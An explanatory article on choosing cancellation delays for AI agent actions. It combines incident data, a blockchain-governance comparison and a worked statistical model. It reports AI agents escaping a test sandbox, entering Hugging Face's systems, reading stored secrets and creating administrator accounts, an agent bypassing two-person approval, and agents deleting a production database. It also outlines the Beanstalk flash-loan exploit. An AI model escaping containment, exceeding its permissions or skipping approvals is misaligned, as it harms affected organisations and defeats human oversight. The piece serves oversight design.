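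The delay before a cancellation takes effect can use up much of a short window. If the shop manager's cancellation spends 23 seconds in a queue, she has only 29 of her remaining 52 seconds to notice the email, read it and decide.

### Incidents in which the window closed first

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in failures like Yue's. They took 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as of 17 June 2026. After searching for agents, removing duplicates and checking each case against its sources, they kept 695 incidents. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several.

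They also divided the incidents by autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent acts on its own decisions while the person delegates, approves or observes. The table lists the three kinds of failure most directly related to whether a person could have stopped the agent.

| Kind of failure | Definition | Low autonomy | High autonomy | All |
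|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention | People can see that something is wrong, but too late to prevent the immediate harm | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Somebody recognises the problem, but an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't restore human control | 25 | 17 | 42 |

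Wang and colleagues first grouped incidents in which nobody intervened in time with those in which an attempted stop failed. They later separated the two because the user's options differed. More time can help when nobody intervened in time, but when an attempted stop failed, it helps only if the stop would eventually have worked. They classified the incident with Yue's inbox as a failed stop.

In most of the low-autonomy cases without timely intervention, there was no time to intervene. Apple's phone software, for example, announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had been played, and the false summary reached readers as soon as the software produced it. A high-autonomy agent works through a sequence of operations, so a person could in principle stop it partway, but in these incidents nobody could do so in time.

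A coding agent in Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds, too fast for a person to stop it. An average reader gets through about 36 words in that time. A delay would have had to come before the deletion started. A minute might have been enough for a developer watching the screen, who would only need to see the words "delete" and "production". For a developer away from the screen, the deletion should have waited for approval.

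In another case, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records without pausing, after a request phrased as routine administration. The firm's system logged the export only after the data had left, so nobody reading the log could have prevented it. Even a long delay would not have helped unless the system had also announced the export before it began.

The counts don't measure how common these failures are. Wang and colleagues caution that the counts describe publicly reported cases, and they decline to draw conclusions from differences between the counts. The collections also contain only failures, so they omit mistakes that a person cancelled in time. When the researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 others.

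Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed well on the kind of failure and the level of autonomy. But news reports seldom record how an agent was set up, such as whether it needed approval, and the study gives no distribution of how much time people had or needed. The study can therefore support the case for a delay, but not a specific number of seconds.

Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on a checkpoint just because it exists. In December 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A cancellation window has the same weakness if the agent's permissions let it skip the wait.

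### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them with the tests.

The times of OpenAI's alerts and responses come from OpenAI's own technical report. The outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focused on what the agents did and why, so it does not independently confirm those times. The times at Hugging Face come from that company's reconstruction, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises. All times are in UTC.

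| Date | Event or signal | Human response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents at OpenAI exchange messages and reach the internet when they shouldn't | An internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a test; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows a service outage late on 4 July | Responders take the service offline; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
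| 9 July, 04:01 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside OpenAI | None reported |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems | Nobody gets a page |
| 13 July, about 13:00 | The intrusion is still under way | Hugging Face cuts the agents' access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

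According to TinyFish, the agents' access was cut about 105 hours after they first gained full control of an outside machine. The approximate time of the cut in the table is based on that figure. OpenAI didn't realise until a week later that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

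Hugging Face's security software produced signals during the intrusion, but nobody was paged. Noze attributes this to a failure to connect the signals, while Anzenna's blog post *The agent was cheating on a test* concludes that the software connected them correctly but didn't page anyone. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the connected signals eventually revealed the attack.

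The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems early on a Saturday morning, and the company cut their access on Monday. If its software had been able to hold the agents' actions there until a person could check them, the hold would have had to last about 56 hours to cover the weekend. If someone had been paged and had responded, an hour might have been enough.

No agent announced what it was about to do, either, so there was no cancellation window to lengthen. An agent that is getting round its limits has little reason to give notice, so a monitor or restriction outside the agent has to start the delay. People also could not have checked every action. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them from 11 July alone. At ten seconds each, one person would have needed 21 hours to check that day's actions. A hold is practical only for a few kinds of action, such as a first connection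 to an outside system or the creation of an administrator account.

People did look at OpenAI's alert of 27 June. They had identified the source and had days to stop the run, but advised against stopping it. In the earlier formula, the low term was $r$, the chance of recognising the mistake. More time would not necessarily have raised $r$, but information from May might have. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' messages to one another or understand their importance.

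Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents entered Hugging Face during later tests, which OpenAI would also have had to call off. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later, after changes that it believed had closed the gap. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

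Time mattered more on 19 July. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents kept working until then. According to OpenAI's log, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, at 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. To prevent that, a person would have had to investigate and act within that time on a Sunday. An automatic pause when the alert fired could have given the responders the whole afternoon to investigate, but it would have delayed the test. The monitoring tool at first linked the alert only to unusual account activity, so the pause would have had to cover any run that might be responsible.

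Pressing stop did not end the incident at OpenAI, just as it had not for Yue. An administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 on 19 July remained until 00:55 the next day. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. For an organisation, $T_{\text{stop}}$ includes the time needed to find every copy of the agent and every account it has made.

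After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That should shorten the 56 hours, but it wouldn't have changed the outcome at OpenAI on 27 June, when the on-call staff had the alert and let the run continue.

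## Blockchain votes that wait a day or two before taking effect

The agents that entered Hugging Face gave no notice, but some organisations that run on blockchains publish every change to their software a day or more before it can take effect. In April 2022 a thief emptied Beanstalk, a digital-currency project, through a proposal that had been public for a day. In July 2024 opponents of a $24 million transfer at Compound, a lending service, got it cancelled.

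### How a vote becomes a change

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single owner can alter it. It can store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and act on instructions. A *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO) is a group that controls such programs by voting. Members hold tokens, which anyone can usually buy on an exchange, and each token generally carries one vote.

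A member with enough tokens posts a proposal containing a written description and the instructions the blockchain will run if the vote passes. Members then vote, usually for a few days. An approved proposal goes into a *timelock*, a program that holds the change for a fixed time before anyone can execute it. During the wait, everyone can see the change and when it can take effect.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) examines 48 DAOs, 24 of which vote on the blockchain itself. Nine of those 24 have no delay between approval and execution, and the rest wait between one and three days. The delay lets users who dislike a change withdraw their money before it takes effect, even if they have no power to cancel it. In 11 of the 24, a named authority, or *vetoer*, can cancel the change.

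### Beanstalk's day of warning

Beanstalk issued a currency called the Bean, which it tried to keep worth one dollar. People who deposited money in the project received votes in return. Ordinary proposals went through a longer vote, but an emergency proposal with two-thirds support could take effect 24 hours after its author posted it, so that members could repair the software quickly.

The attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans, enough to earn the right to make proposals, and posted two, numbered 18 and 19, on Saturday 16 April 2022. A little over 24 hours later, the attacker took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction, or the blockchain undoes the whole transaction. The attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, withdrew the project's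 funds and repaid the loan. According to The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million*, the steps from borrowing to repayment took less than 13 seconds.

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 incidents at DAOs, puts the damage from the Beanstalk attack at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Much of the difference came from the collapse in the value of Beans, Beanstalk's stablecoin.

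Beanstalk's three developers noticed both proposals, which anyone could see on the project's website. They said so at a public meeting on the day of the theft, according to the transcript Beanstalk published. It was the first time anyone had posted a proposal without the development team knowing beforehand, and they found this odd. One proposal was readable and would have sent $250,000 in Beans to Ukraine. They took the other for a duplicate and "didn't think much of it".

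*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that proposal 18 pointed to an address where the attacker had not yet placed a program. The attacker had worked out the address in advance and created the program there during the theft, so nobody could have read the proposal in full during the 24-hour wait.

Anyone watching the tally would also have seen little support for the proposal until the last few seconds. As Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains, Beanstalk counted the votes a person held at that moment, even if they had only just acquired them. Many DAOs record each member's votes at a fixed time before voting starts, so a loan taken out later adds no votes.

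Beanstalk's 24-hour delay started when the proposal was posted, and there was no delay after the vote. The program and the votes appeared only in the transaction that took the money, so a longer wait before the vote would not have revealed them, though it might have given somebody time to wonder why the address was empty. A second 24-hour delay, starting when the vote passed, would have defeated this attack, because the attacker could not have used the stolen money to repay the loan within the same transaction.

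The developers controlled the software and could also have stopped the attack on Saturday by pausing Beanstalk and switching off voting, as they did after the theft. But they believed the voting system was secure, and they said at the meeting that they were not in charge of the project. In February a user had asked whether there would be an emergency group able to block attacks, and had pointed out that the rules didn't account for flash loans. The developers' account replied that this was "not a concern in any capacity" until the votes could be traded.

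An agent's announcement can have the same gap as proposal 18. Suppose the shop's agent announces that in an hour it will download and run a script to tidy the customer list. The manager can't tell from the announcement what the script will actually do. The agent should download the script first, show it to her, and run exactly that copy. If an announcement refers to anything she can't open, the program should not start the countdown.

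### Compound's proposal 289

Compound's members vote with a token called COMP. In May 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large investor known only as Humpy, asked Compound to place 92,000 COMP in an investment scheme that the group ran. Members objected to giving the group control of the money. A larger request on 15 July failed by 578,660 votes to 118,530. On 24 July the group tried again with proposal 289.

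*Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the proposal's description on the voting site Tally, stated that 499,000 COMP, 5 percent of the COMP that Compound held in reserve, would go to the scheme for a year. Members could see where the money would go without decoding the proposal, though they disagreed about whether its safeguards were good enough.

Compound had also hired a security company, OpenZeppelin, to monitor the votes with its software. OpenZeppelin's *Compound Case Study* describes alerts that go to the members' chat channel. According to OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi*, the company's head of information security, Michael Lewellen, noticed unusual voting patterns and warned the members. The company is describing its own success, but Haig's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* also reports that the proposal passed despite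 analysts' warnings.

Despite the warning, the proposal passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Pahari and colleagues found that supporters cast 563,591 of the votes in favour in the last 34 minutes. Before that, the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favour, almost the same number as the failed attempt two weeks earlier. Anyone who checked the tally an hour before the close would have expected it to fail again. The last vote came eight minutes before the end, which left opponents almost no time to find another 49,000 votes.

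The late votes explain the result better than apathy, which Pahari and colleagues give as a partial cause. They say that fewer people voted against each successive proposal, but total votes against rose by about 55,000 between the last two attempts. Three of the DAOs in their study (Angle, Origin and Frax) extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the required turnout late, and another, Lido, accepts only votes against on the last day.

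Compound's timelock then held the transfer for two days. Opponents of the transfer now knew everything that mattered, but none of them could cancel it. According to OpenZeppelin (2020), the first version of Compound's voting software had a guardian who could cancel any proposal before it took effect. By July 2024, only the person who had made a proposal could cancel it.

On the day the vote passed, opponents of the transfer submitted proposal 290, which would have given a group of trusted members control of the timelock and the power to cancel changes, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. But a change to Compound's rules took about seven days from proposal to execution, and the transfer had only a two-day wait, so proposal 290 would have taken effect about five days after the transfer could go ahead.

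So Compound negotiated with Humpy and agreed to create a product that would pay 30 percent of its reserves each year to COMP holders who deposited their tokens, if he withdrew proposal 289. OpenZeppelin says he agreed to cancel immediately, but CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reports that he missed the first deadline. He did cancel the proposal, and Compound's members later voted to appoint a vetoer.

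Humpy had reasons to bargain that the Beanstalk attacker lacked. His group had bought about 564,000 COMP, then worth some $27 million, and would probably have lost money if other investors had abandoned Compound. The Beanstalk attacker had repaid the loan and left. A two-day wait might have helped Compound much less against somebody who only wanted to take the money.

### Public notice and assigned watchers

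| | Beanstalk, April 2022 | Compound's proposal 289, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time from posting to execution | 24 hours | About seven days |
| Time between the vote and execution | None | Two days |
| What a reader could learn beforehand | A gift to Ukraine, and an address with no code | 499,000 COMP would go to the Golden Boys' scheme |
| Who was watching | The developers, who had no set duty to check | A company hired to monitor votes |
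| Who could stop it | The developers, by pausing the software | The proposer |
| Result | Theft of about $77 million in outside assets | Cancelled after a deal |

The people with the authority to stop the change at Beanstalk had looked at it but didn't recognise it as an attack. At Compound, the watchers recognised the problem but had to persuade the proposer to cancel. Public notice or a cancel button alone therefore isn't enough. The person who receives the notice has to be able to understand the action and stop it, and has to know that this is their job.

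Giving everyone the power to cancel doesn't solve this. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attack in November 2023 on Indexed Finance, a project for managing investments. The attacker bought votes, proposed to take over the project's funds, voted, and then sold the votes before voting closed. Because the attacker no longer held enough votes, the rules allowed anyone to cancel the proposal, but nobody did, much like the hospital staff who assumed that an alarm was somebody else's problem. Members narrowly voted the proposal down.

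A vetoer helps only if they are paying attention. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks in which somebody acquired enough votes to push a proposal through. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted person or group could block the proposal. Yuan Finance also had a vetoer, but the vetoer did not use the power and the attack succeeded. Ten cases are too few to estimate how much a vetoer helps.

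Watching also costs money. A later proposal on Tally valued a year of OpenZeppelin's services to Compound, starting in the third quarter of 2025, at $4 million, a sixth of what proposal 289 would have moved. A shop would not pay that much to check its emails, but it can decide which employee is responsible for them each day.

A vetoer can also abuse the power. At Venus, another lending service, most votes favoured a proposal to take over the treasury, and the vetoer cancelled it. That protected the money, but the vetoer could also cancel a proposal that members had good reasons to want. This risk matters less to the shop, where the manager is supposed to overrule the agent.

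### Why the wait lasts days

Designers of these systems explain why they want a delay more often than why it has a particular length. Pahari and colleagues say that a delay gives people time to take their money out. Wango and colleagues say that it gives members time to resist a malicious change, though it also slows legitimate ones. Neither reason leads to a specific number of days.

How often people check for notices gives a rough justification for a delay of two days or more. If someone looks at the list of waiting changes once a day, a change may have been waiting for almost 24 hours when she first sees it. A one-day delay could then leave her only minutes to act, while a two-day delay always leaves her at least 24 hours. If nobody looks between Friday evening and Monday morning, a two-day delay can expire unseen, while a three-day delay leaves her about nine hours.

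In general, the delay has to be at least the longest gap between the person's checks plus the time they need to read the notice and act. An alert can shorten the gap if it reaches somebody. The shop manager could use the same rule for a list of routine actions that she reads every morning, such as changes to next month's prices. For an email about a sale that ends tonight, a delay this long would do more harm than most of the mistakes it prevented.

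The delay also has to cover every action that could let someone take the money. UPCX, a payments project, delayed users' withdrawals but not all administrators' actions. In April 2025 an attacker got into an administrator's account, replaced part of the software and took about $70 million without waiting, according to Wango and colleagues. Amazon's Kiro agent later got past its two-person approval in a similar way.

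## Choosing a delay for one agent action, with numbers

Blockchain projects hold changes for days because they can't know when anyone will look, but a shop is waiting only for its manager and can estimate how she spends her time. In this example, the marketing agent's mistaken discount email will go to 2,000 customers when the delay ends unless the manager cancels it.

### The inputs

All the inputs are illustrative. Response times in each state of presence follow a lognormal distribution, which has only two parameters, a median and a spread, $\sigma$.

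| State of presence | Share of announcements | Median response time | $\sigma$ | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the agent | 25% | 20 seconds | 0.6 | 54 seconds |
| Working on something else | 45% | 6 minutes | 1.2 | 43 minutes |
| Away | 30% | 8 hours | 0.5 | 18 hours |

The 95th percentile is the median multiplied by $e^{1.645\sigma}$. For the first state, that is 20 × 2.68, or 54 seconds.

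The manager recognises the mistake 70 percent of the time when she looks, so $r$ is 0.7. The 20-second median assumes that the notice puts her instruction next to the offer, because an average reader needs 30 seconds to read a 120-word email. The six-minute median lies between the medians for the nurses in intensive care and on the ordinary ward. The eight-hour median represents a night's sleep or a day off.

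### The calculation

The chance of a response within the window $w$ is the lognormal curve that nuclear analysts use for control-room crews. Adding the three states and multiplying by $r$ gives

$$P = r \sum_s p_s\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(w/m_s)}{\sigma_s}\right)$$

where $p_s$ is the share of announcements made in state $s$, and $m_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the median and spread for that state. For a 60-second window:

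1. When she is watching, ln(60/20) is 1.099. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.83, and $\Phi(1.83)$ is 0.966. Multiplying by her 25 percent share gives 0.242.
2. When she is working on something else, ln(60/360) is −1.792. Dividing by 1.2 gives −1.49, and $\Phi(-1.49)$ is 0.068. Multiplying by 45 percent gives 0.030.
3. When she is away, ln(60/28,800) is −6.17. Dividing by 0.5 gives −12.3, and the chance of a response is practically zero.
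4. The sum is 0.272, and 0.272 × 0.7 is 0.19.

A one-minute window therefore stops about 19 percent of mistaken emails. The same steps give the other rows.

| Window | Responds if watching | Responds if working on something else | Responds if away | Responds in time overall | Mistakes cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| 60 seconds | 97% | 7% | 0% | 27% | 19% |
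| 10 minutes | 100% | 66% | 0% | 55% | 38% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 97% | 0% | 69% | 48% |
| 3 hours | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 49% |
| 12 hours | 100% | 100% | 79% | 94% | 66% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 70% |

The chance of cancelling rises quickly over the first hour of delay, then hardly changes for the next two. After an hour, almost all managers who are at work have responded, and almost none who are away have come back. The chance stays near 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) because managers are at work 70 percent of the time and have a 70 percent chance of recognising the mistake. It rises again as absent managers return, then levels off at 70 percent, the chance that a manager recognises the mistake.

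There is no such plateau between the first two states. With a $\sigma$ of 1.2, some managers who are busy with other work respond within a minute and others take most of an hour, so the fastest of them respond before the slowest watchers.

The mean response time over all three states is 2.8 hours, which falls on the plateau. A 2.8-hour window would delay every email almost three times as long as a one-hour window and stop about one more mistake in a hundred.

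### What each extra hour buys

Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails and 10 of them are wrong. Lengthening the cancellation window delays all 1,000 emails so that a person can stop a few more of the 10.

| Longer window | Extra mistakes stopped | Extra waiting, all emails | Waiting per extra mistake stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 3.6 | 164 hours | 45 hours |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1.0 | 833 hours | 860 hours |
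| 1 hour to 3 hours | 0.1 | 2,000 hours | 15,000 hours |
| 1 hour to 12 hours | 1.7 | 11,000 hours | 6,300 hours |
| 12 hours to 24 hours | 0.4 | 12,000 hours | 29,000 hours |

If delaying one email by an hour costs the shop ten cents, extending the delay from ten minutes to an hour is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $86. Extending it from one hour to twelve is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $630. If 100 customers each use the wrong discount on a $40 purchase, the shop gives away $800, so the twelve-hour delay would be worth it. A three-hour delay is a poor choice at almost any hourly cost of delay, because a designer willing to wait more than an hour should wait until the manager is likely to be back.

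The ten-cent figure assumes that every hour of delay costs the same. If a sale ends tonight, waiting may cost nothing until the sale ends and then cost the whole discount.

### Changing one input at a time

| Change | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 19% | 38% | 48% | 66% |
| She recognises 85% of mistakes, not 70% | 3% | 23% | 47% | 58% | 80% |
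| A cancellation takes 30 seconds longer to work | 0% | 14% | 38% | 48% | 66% |
| She is watching 35%, working elsewhere 60%, away 5% | 3% | 27% | 52% | 65% | 69% |

A better description of the action helps the person catch more mistakes, whatever the delay. With the better description, a ten-minute window stops nearly as many mistakes as a one-hour window does with the worse one. Poor descriptions are common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

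The manager may also recognise fewer mistakes when she is busy with other work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they skimmed an agent's requests, and a fifth said they approved by default. People probably under-report these habits. If the manager recognises only half the mistakes, the one-hour window stops 39 percent of all mistakes instead of 48.

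A slower stop matters most when the window is short. An extra 30 seconds takes five points off the 60-second window and makes the ten-second window useless. If the manager needs ten more minutes to reach another computer, as Yue had to run to hers, a ten-minute window is also useless, but the one-hour window loses less than half a point.

The last row describes an agent that announces its emails only during opening hours. A one-hour window then works about as well as a twelve-hour window does without this restriction, but the agent can't announce an email drafted at night until morning.

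### Windows that depend on presence

A single window has to be long enough for the slowest state, so it delays emails longer than necessary in the other two. To give the manager a 95% chance of responding in time, the window has to last 13 hours, even when she has the notice in front of her.

If the system knows which state she is in, it can use a separate window for each.

| Arrangement | Mistakes cancelled | Median wait, correct emails | Mean wait, correct emails | Emails she must answer |
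|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour for every email | 48.1% | 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
| 13 hours for every email | 66.5% | 13 hours | 13 hours | None |
| 54 seconds, 43 minutes or 18 hours, by presence | 66.5% | 43 minutes | 5.7 hours | None |
| 54 seconds or 43 minutes; if away, keep waiting | 67.6% | 43 minutes | 3.0 hours | 30% |
| Keep waiting for every email | 70.0% | 7 minutes | 2.8 hours | All |

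The presence-dependent windows stop as many mistakes as the 13-hour window with less than half the average wait. If the agent keeps waiting when a window expires while the manager is away, it stops more mistakes and the average wait is shorter. An 18-hour window delays every email by as long as a slow manager needs, whereas a held email goes out as soon as she replies, after nine hours on average.

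By the same arithmetic, holding every email until the manager approves it is better than a 24-hour window. Both stop about 70 percent of mistakes, but half of the held emails go out within seven minutes. This assumes that she approves a correct email as quickly as she would cancel a wrong one, always replies eventually, and reads the hundredth request as carefully as the first. If answering every request lowers the share of mistakes she recognizes from 70 to 60 percent, holding every email stops fewer mistakes than holding only those that come up while she is away.

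So for this email, a reasonable design gives her about a minute if she is watching and three-quarters of an hour if she is working on something else. If she is away, the agent keeps waiting, but if the offer is about to end, it drops the email after a deadline. The rule would apply to few actions. In a sample of nearly a million requests from agents to use tools, Anthropic's own model judged that only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of one was an email to a customer.

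Some software already chooses the expiry rule by type of action. Developers of the agent described in *Magentic-UI* (2025) label each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks the user to approve "always" actions, such as uploading a file, and carries out "never" actions, such as scrolling a page, without asking. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether approval is needed.

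A delay that depends on whether the manager is watching catches fewer mistakes if the system wrongly thinks she is. Suppose the system makes this error in one of every five cases when she is working on something else, because her computer is active. She then gets 54 seconds to cancel when she may need 43 minutes, and the share of mistakes cancelled falls from 66.5 to 61 percent. The opposite error only delays an email by 42 minutes, so the system should assume the less attentive state when it is unsure.

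Whether the person cancels in time depends on her habits as well as her location. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent as it worked, while 52 percent said they checked the result afterward. Someone who only checks afterward is effectively away during the cancellation window, even if she is at her desk.

### A model that separates the delays

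The calculation treats a response as a single length of time, but *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three. The researchers trained software to decide when to warn a person about a danger, such as a car merging from the left, and how much to say. Their model includes a comprehension time, after which the person has heard enough to know what to do, a reaction delay before she starts, and a follow-through time during which she keeps doing it. Each spoken word takes about 0.3 seconds.

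In a simulated spacecraft landing, software that ignored all the delays succeeded 22 percent of the time. Allowing for the time it takes to deliver a message raised this to 94 percent, and also allowing for the reaction delay raised it to 97 percent. In simulated driving, the three success rates were 28, 87 and 93 percent. Most of the gain came from allowing for message delivery time, which designers of on-screen notices can also forget.

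Hsu and colleagues then made the simulated people slower than those the software was trained on. Software trained on delays averaging two time steps succeeded about 97 percent of the time when the delay was two steps or shorter, but never when it was three. Even software trained for exactly three steps succeeded only 11 percent of the time, because the spacecraft was falling and the warning couldn't come early enough.

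An email can wait, so the designer can lengthen the window if people respond slowly. The failure would also be more gradual, because real response times vary around the median. If the watching manager's median is 40 seconds instead of 20, the 60-second window stops 15 percent of mistakes instead of 19. In both cases, though, allowing too little time is the worse error, because it defeats the purpose of the warning, while allowing too much only delays every action slightly.

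No people took part in these tests. A language model estimated how quickly a person would understand each word, and the reaction delay came from earlier studies of drivers. The tests don't account for a person being out of the room, which is the state that most affects the manager's window. Their follow-through time doesn't apply to the email calculation, since one click can be enough.

Hsu and colleagues put the instruction before the reason, as in "Slow down to avoid the left merging vehicle", so that the driver can act before the sentence ends. That is another reason to put the terms of the offer at the top of the agent's notice.

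### Measuring response times

A team can replace the invented inputs with its own. For each announcement, the program records the presence state, the length of the window, and the times at which the notice arrived, the manager opened it, and any cancellation took effect.

Ordinary logs collect useful cases slowly. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, so collecting 59 interruptions would take about 1,100 to 1,700 turns. Mistaken emails may be rarer. If the shop's agent sends 20 emails a week and 1 in 100 is wrong, collecting 59 mistaken emails will take nearly six years. Correct emails don't help, because when the manager lets one go out, the shop can't tell whether they read it and agreed or didn't read it.

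The team therefore has to plant mistakes, and two recent experiments could serve as models for this drill. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant supervised 18 actions by an assistant, of which 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went too far. Afterwards, participants marked each action that had gone through as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. This step separates people who missed a problem from people who didn't mind it. Salerno and colleagues report that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

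*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment comparing descriptions of the same action. It divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, ranging from a conventional prompt to one that organised the evidence around the action's cumulative consequences, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Two screens presented the same facts in different layouts, so any difference in results between them would come from the layout alone. The researchers planned to record decision time and confidence as well as approvals. They included legitimate requests because otherwise a screen that led people to reject everything would appear to work well.

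A shop's drill should contain far fewer mistakes than 7 in 18, because people find more mistakes when they expect them. The manager may cancel a planted mistake, open it and let it go through, or never open it. The first two outcomes give $r$. The third counts toward the response curve, because she had no chance to recognise the mistake. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), an analysis of replies on a social network for AI agents, similarly separates whether a reply comes from how fast it comes.

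### Unanswered windows

The unanswered windows must stay in the data, because dropping them can make a window that is too short look long enough. Suppose the shop uses a 60-second window and keeps only the responses that arrived. With the inputs above, those responses come from 27 percent of the announcements, and 95 percent of them came within 51 seconds. The true 95th percentile is 13 hours, but a log of 60-second windows can't contain a response that took longer than 60 seconds.

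If a ten-minute window closes without a reply, the team knows that the response would have taken more than ten minutes. Statisticians call this observation *right-censored*, meaning that the time observed is a lower limit on the real one (*Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, 2017). Researchers treat people who never answer a web survey in the same way, for example in *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020).

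The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* uses both kinds of record. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to computer programs that the researchers stopped before they had finished. Written as a response curve, it is

$$F(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a time when at least one response came, $d_i$ is the number of responses at that time, and $n_i$ is the number of windows still open and unanswered just before $t_i$.

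For example, a team runs ten drills while the manager is working on something else. Seven use a ten-minute window, and she responds to four of them, after 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes. The other three use a one-hour window, and she responds to two of them, after 20 and 30 minutes.

1. The first four responses come when 10, 9, 8 and 7 windows are open. The share still unanswered falls to 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 60 percent.
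2. At ten minutes, three windows close. The share stays at 60 percent, but only three windows remain open.
3. The response at 20 minutes multiplies the share by 2/3, giving 40 percent.
4. The response at 30 minutes multiplies it by 1/2, giving 20 percent.

She responds to an estimated 40 percent of announcements within ten minutes and 80 percent within thirty. Dropping the four unanswered drills would give 67 percent and 100 percent. Counting them as announcements she would never answer would give 40 percent and 60 percent. The 60 percent is too low because three of the windows had closed by thirty minutes, and she might have responded if they had stayed open.

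The method assumes that the reason a window closed is unrelated to how long the person would have taken to respond. *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) states that no statistical test can prove this. If window length depends on whether the person is present, pooling data from the different presence states breaks the assumption, because a person who is watching gets shorter windows and also responds fastest. The team should estimate one curve per state and assign window lengths at random within each state.

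A drill also allows a simpler solution. The planted email never goes out, so the program can show the planned countdown and keep recording cancellations after it reaches zero. If the manager presses cancel 40 minutes after the announcement, the team learns that she needed 40 minutes, and the program can tell her that it was a test.

### How many trials a 95th percentile needs

The simplest estimate of a high percentile is the slowest response in the sample. It is too low if every trial happened to fall below the true percentile. For the 95th percentile, each trial has a 0.95 chance of doing so, and the chance that all $n$ do is $0.95^n$. To be confident at level $\beta$ that the slowest response is at or above the percentile $\gamma$, the team needs

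$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\beta)}{\ln \gamma}$$

trials. This is Wilks's method. Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization*, used it to choose how many of 2,714 drums of nuclear waste to measure, since each measurement took more than a month. Most of the figures in the table are theirs, and the one for 45 trials comes from the National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012).

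| Percentile | Confidence | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 90% | 22 |
| 95th | 50% | 14 |
| 95th | 78% | 30 |
| 95th | 90% | 45 |
| 95th | 95% | 59 |
| 99th | 95% | 299 |

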